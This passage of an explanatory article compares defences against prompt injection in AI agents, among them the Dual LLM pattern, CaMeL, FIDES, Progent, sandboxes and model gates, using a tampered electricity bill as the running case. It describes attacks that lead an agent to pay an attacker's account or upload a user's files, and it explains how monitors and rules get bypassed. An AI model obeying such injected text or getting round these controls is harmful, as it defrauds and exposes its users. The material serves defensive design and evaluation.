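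People who secure databases can insist on a defense that stops every injection attack because one exists. Nobody has such a defense for an agent that must judge whether a vague email justifies a payment, so an approval model that misses 1% of attacks may be the best protection available. Willison's objection is strongest where code could have made the decision instead of a model.

In April 2023, Willison proposed a design that gives code more of the decisions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides the agent's work between two models. A privileged model reads only trusted text, mainly the user's request, and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails, bills and other untrusted text, but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

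Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the email under a name such as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then issues a command to summarize VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as VAR2 and shows it to the user. An instruction in the email may spoil the summary, but it can't change what the privileged model does next, because that model never receives either text. Willison's one exception is that the controller may pass on an answer that code can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

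He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. A user can also paste hostile text into the request.

The design has another flaw, which Willison learned of two years later. With the electricity bill, the privileged model would request the account number in VAR1 and order a payment to it. The quarantined model reads the attacker's sentence and may return the attacker's number. If it does, the money goes to the wrong account even though the plan is exactly what the user wanted.

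### CaMeL on the electricity bill

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers described in 2025, fixes this flaw by recording where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to email a colleague. Applied to the bill, it works like this:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request but not the bill, and writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The program opens the bill, has the quarantined model find the amount and the account number, and sends the amount to the account.
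2. An interpreter, ordinary software that carries out the program, opens the bill and tags its text with its source and with who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
3. The quarantined model reads the bill and returns an amount and an account number in a required format. If the attacker's sentence fools it, it returns the attacker's number.
4. The interpreter copies the bill's tags to both values, because both came from the bill.
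5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that the recipient must be an account the user trusts. If the number isn't on the user's list, the interpreter refuses the payment or asks the user.

The attacker can influence the two values but can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before anyone opened the bill. The account number keeps its tag even if the attacker manipulates the quarantined model.

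A legitimate bill would fail the same check if the user had never saved the supplier's account, since its account number also comes from a document. The policy checks only whether the user's own records support the payment, not whether the payment is fraudulent, so it works well when those records are complete. Because the attacker could also change the amount, the policy needs a separate limit on it.

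With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the types of injection it was designed to stop succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes these figures from CaMeL's developers, who also found that it used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

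CaMeL reduced completed tasks more in other tests. In AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues found that it was the most effective of the ten defences overall but reduced completed tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models. Weaker models may struggle to write a complete program in advance. CaMeL also needs policies for every new set of tools, so Ma and colleagues left it out of their tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended jobs. The AgentDyn paper does report a test of CaMeL, in which no attacks succeeded and the agents completed no tasks.

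CaMeL can still leak information through what the program does rather than through the values it sends. If a program contacts a website only when a private file mentions a certain name, the site's owner can learn whether the file mentions it. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general type. They did not try to stop a hostile document from producing a misleading summary, which can do harm if the user acts on it.

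### Labels on everything the agent reads

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that attaches security labels to data and carries them along as programs use it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets out the usual labels for agents. Data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and either public (L) or secret (H). When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label:

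T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H,

where ⊔ means "combined with". A finer system labels each document with the people who may read it. If Ann and Bob may read one report, and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

An ordinary agent reads everything as one text, so a single untrusted email makes the whole text untrusted, along with any action the model then proposes. A rule against payments based on untrusted text would stop the attack on the bill, but it would also stop the agent from paying anything after it had opened its first bill.

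*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that tries to keep the agent's text trusted for longer. When a tool returns something that would make the label more restrictive, FIDES hides the result in a variable and gives the agent only the variable's name. Other results stay visible. If the agent needs a detail from the hidden result, a quarantined model reads the variable and must answer in a preset format, such as yes or no.

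Developers can choose to trust narrow answers, such as yes or no, more than free text. A yes or no cannot contain an instruction or an account number, though an attacker may still be able to cause the wrong answer. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the agent choose each step after the previous one finishes, so the agent can change its plan when a tool returns something unexpected.

Both systems reach the same result on the electricity bill. FIDES labels the bill untrusted, and the account number keeps that label when the quarantined model extracts it. A policy that requires a trusted recipient then blocks the payment.

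With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, injections worked again, so hiding untrusted text was not enough by itself. Hiding text reduced completed tasks by 6.3% without policy enforcement. With the policy enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent on GPT-4o and 16% more on OpenAI's o1, because it could keep working after receiving untrusted text.

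These rules depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trustworthy, and someone has to label the output of every tool. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. An unlabeled email from a stranger could then get past the policy without any clever wording.

### Rules that change with the task

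A fixed policy that suits bill payments may be useless for booking a flight. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) therefore have a model write new rules for each request, while code enforces them. The rules allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments, for instance allowing payments only to a certain account. Forbidding rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. It tells the agent why the call was blocked, and the agent can try something else.

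A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has read anything untrusted. But a request rarely covers everything the agent will need. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, and the first rules allow only a search for that email. The email contains instructions to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes allowing tools for reading email and posting to Slack. One of the messages contains an injected instruction to send the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model might propose allowing that as well.

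Progent's code can't tell which proposal is honest, but it can tell which ones add permissions. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that P already allowed every call that P′ allows. Anything else is an expansion. To find out which it is, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Here it searches for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. Narrowings take effect immediately, but expansions need approval. Between approvals, the permissions can therefore only stay the same or shrink, whatever the model has read. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

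This guarantee doesn't ensure that the remaining permissions are right. The user's request to pay the electricity bill doesn't specify an account, so the first rules might allow a payment to anyone. After reading the tampered bill, the model could restrict payments to the attacker's account. Progent would apply that change without asking for approval because it narrows the permissions. If the first rules instead allow no payments, adding the account expands the permissions, and whoever approves the change has to know which account belongs to the supplier.

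Approval can mean accepting every expansion, refusing every expansion, following a rule for each tool, or asking a person. Shi and colleagues tested several of these settings on AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First rules only, never updated | 2.5% |
| All expansions accepted | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and each expansion | 0% |

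On Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% when all expansions were accepted. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and handwritten rules stopped them all.

The 1.0% is a good result, but monotonic confinement contributed nothing to it, because Progent accepted every request for more permissions. The rate was low because the model seldom asked for what the attacker needed. The 0% for human review rests partly on the researchers' assumption that a careful reviewer would refuse to add a malicious address. Such reviews would at least be infrequent, since only 6% of updates expanded permissions.

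### When attackers adapt to the rules

Most of these figures come from fixed attacks, the kind of test that made many input screens and trained models look far safer than they were. But Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on the model that updates Progent's rules, and reported only marginal increases in attack success. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds security tools for agents, published an independent test in June 2026.

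They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping the model would add it to the rules. Each figure below is an average of three runs.

| | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
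| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The office tasks provide no evidence about Progent, because the agent ignored those injections even without it. Across the other two settings, attack success fell from about 39% to 6% with the fixed attack and 4% with the adaptive one.

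The adaptive attack probably did worse because it was weak. Its gentler wording may have lost more by making the agent less likely to obey than it gained by persuading the model that wrote the rules. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one such attack and eight user tasks in each setting, and their work has not been peer-reviewed. They also didn't try an attack that uses only permitted actions, which they name as the next experiment. Progent stopped the agent from completing more than half of the Slack tasks it could otherwise complete, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

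AutoDojo gives better evidence, because its attacker revises each text based on what has worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 52.4% of the time with no defence. The best of four earlier adaptive attacks reached 5.1% against Progent. Among the defences with low success rates for fixed attacks, Progent was the only one for which AutoDojo didn't raise the rate substantially. A stronger attack is still possible, because Ma and colleagues developed their texts against one rule-writing model and tested them against another.

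CaMeL also resisted AutoDojo, as did ROPE, a 2026 system from several of the same researchers. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive argument comes from untrusted text rather than from the user. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording alone can't defeat either system if its policies are correct, because the source of a value stays the same however the attacker phrases the text around it.

Progent's effect on task completion varied much more than its security. On AgentDojo, it lowered the completion rate by at most 7 percentage points. On AgentDyn, the two agents completed 46.7% and 36.7% of tasks without Progent, and each completed less than 7% with it. Attack success on AgentDyn was low partly because the agents completed so few tasks.

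### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic

A sandbox applies rules to everything an agent runs, without inspecting individual tool calls. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can read files and change those in the project folder, but has no network access by default. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84%, because most routine work stays within the limits and no longer needs approval.

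Such limits help most when the harmful instructions come through the user's own request, as they did in the phishing exercise where Claude Code sent out an employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all trust the user's request, and Progent might even have written rules to allow the upload. A sandbox that blocked access to the credentials file, or blocked the outgoing upload, would have stopped the theft no matter who asked for it.

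Limits on outgoing traffic can still allow too much. In a case that an outsider reported to Anthropic, hidden instructions in a file led Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on a service that its rules allowed it to contact. The sandbox worked as designed but did not stop the upload. Anthropic had regarded its list of permitted sites as a list of destinations, but now treats each entry as permission to use everything the site offers. It fixed the problem by blocking traffic to the service unless it carries the credential issued for the user's own session.

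The banking agent could have the same problem. A rule that allows it to contact only the bank's website would still let it send money to any account, so the rule has to limit payees as well as websites.

Code that enforces permissions can also have ordinary bugs. Narisetty and colleagues cite James Anderson's 1972 standard that such code should check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough to verify. Anthropic's experience is a reason to prefer software that attackers have already tested heavily, because widely used sandboxing software held up, while the part that failed in Claude Cowork was a filter Anthropic had written itself. Anthropic also fixed three flaws that let Claude Code act on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project.

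A sandbox offers less protection if the agent can get permission to leave it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command has to run inside, so a persuasive injection or a tired user can lead to a command running outside the sandbox. Claude Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine that can access only chosen folders, and the user's credentials stay outside it. This is safer for people who can't judge a shell command, but it hides the agent's activity from the security software that companies use to monitor their computers.

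### Requests that leave too much open

Costa and colleagues have a precise way to describe when an agent needs to read untrusted text before it can choose its actions. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that would complete a task when the available data is d. The task is data independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d that might occur,

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data turns out to be. "Send me today's weather report" is data independent, but "do the tasks on my to-do list" isn't, since different lists require different actions.

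A developer can either keep the agent from reading the to-do list, so the work doesn't get done, or let the list influence the agent's actions. AutoDojo suggests that current systems often use the first approach. For many requests that left the action to a document, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read data, so an injection had no harmful tool to use. The same restriction would stop the agent from carrying out legitimate items on the list. Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks of this kind the deepest open problem for defences outside the model.

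Asking the user to approve each item would let the work continue but bring back approval fatigue. Organisations can reduce the number of questions by granting some permissions in advance. An office might let any colleague request slides from a shared folder by email, but never let payroll files leave the office. Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden, and Willison, after two decades in application security, says he still finds such policies hard to get right.

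Even precise rules leave some harmful choices open. Progent doesn't try to stop an attacker from steering an agent towards one legitimate hotel rather than another, because the user has authorised the agent to book either. Shi and colleagues removed two such attacks from their tests. They argue, reasonably, that someone who controls a hotel's description can lie in it, which would mislead a human reader too. But the user still ends up in the wrong hotel, and a score of zero successful attacks wouldn't include that harm.

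### What rules, gates and people can decide

A permission rule can decide only questions that someone has stated in terms code can check. Gates and people can handle less precise questions, but they make more mistakes.

| | Permission rule | Gate | Person who confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to deciding | Whether a value is on a list, within a limit or from a trusted source | Whether an action plausibly serves the request | What the user wants, and facts that need an outside check |
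| Poorly suited to | Unforeseen tasks | Facts that its input doesn't contain | Frequent or technical questions |
| Effect of rewording | None, unless a model writes or updates the rule | Can change the verdict | Can mislead the person |
| Main cost | Writing and upkeep | Delay and false positives | Interruptions |

Having code deal with the clear cases and send the rest to a gate works only if the right cases reach the gate. In the 2026 workshop paper *Who Guards the Guard?*, Quincozes, Souza and colleagues tested such a combination on agents that read files, web addresses and tables. Code rules ran first, and the model was consulted only if the code also found suspicious patterns in the text.

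The combination stopped all 228 attempts that used the attacks the researchers had worked with while building it. They then froze the design and wrote 42 new attacks, of which 23 (54.76%) succeeded. The success rate was the same with the code rules alone, because in 744 runs the patterns never matched and the system never called the model.

Some of the code in this test looked for known suspicious phrases. Such a check gives the same answer every time, but an attacker can get past it by rewording, as they can with an input screen. A permission rule has to check something that rewording can't change, such as the account number or the size of a payment. The test also shows that phrases in the attacker's text shouldn't determine whether the gate reviews an action.

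The model did only slightly better when it checked everything, letting through 50.6% of the new attacks on average. In 33 of the 744 runs in this separate test, the model failed to return a valid answer, and the system then passed the text along unchecked. A gate that controls payments is safer if it blocks when it receives no valid answer.

### A layered way to pay the bill

For the electricity bill, code can fix the payee, a gate can judge what remains unclear, and a person can confirm the exceptions. One such design would work as follows:

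1. The user saves the supplier's account number through the bank's own app. The agent has no tool for changing saved payees.
2. The payment tool accepts the name of a saved payee and an amount. Code looks up the account, so the agent can't supply an account number at all.
3. Code enforces limits, such as one payment to the supplier each month and no more than £150.
4. The gate reviews every payment that passes the limits. It receives the user's request, the proposed payment, and the dates and amounts of earlier payments from the bank's records. It doesn't receive the bill or the agent's explanation. It can block a payment but can't add a payee or raise a limit.
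5. Code sends the exceptions to the user, including new payees, changed accounts, larger amounts and payments that the gate has blocked. It writes the question from the bank's records and shows the saved account beside the proposed one.

Even if the attacker's sentence fools the agent, the payment tool has no field where the agent could enter the attacker's account. The agent can only request a change of payee, and that request goes to the user. The attacker could still change the amount from £84 to £140, and the gate might allow this if winter bills are often that high. But the extra money would go to the supplier, so the attacker would gain nothing and the user could ask for it back.

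The user has to check honest changes of bank account as well as fraudulent ones. If 10 of 1,000 bills give a new account and one of those ten is fraudulent, the user gets 10 questions instead of 1,000 requests for approval, and can more realistically give each one careful attention. The user may still miss the fraud, since the testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The user should therefore phone the supplier on a previously saved number before approving a changed account, which may delay payment by a day.

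This works for electricity because a household has few suppliers and they rarely change their accounts. An agent that pays a different contractor every day would send the user far more questions, and a company might prefer to have its accounts department check new payees before the agent can use them. In either case, the weak point is when someone saves an account. If the attacker gets a false number onto the list, the payment tool will use it for every later bill, and the gate will not detect anything unusual.
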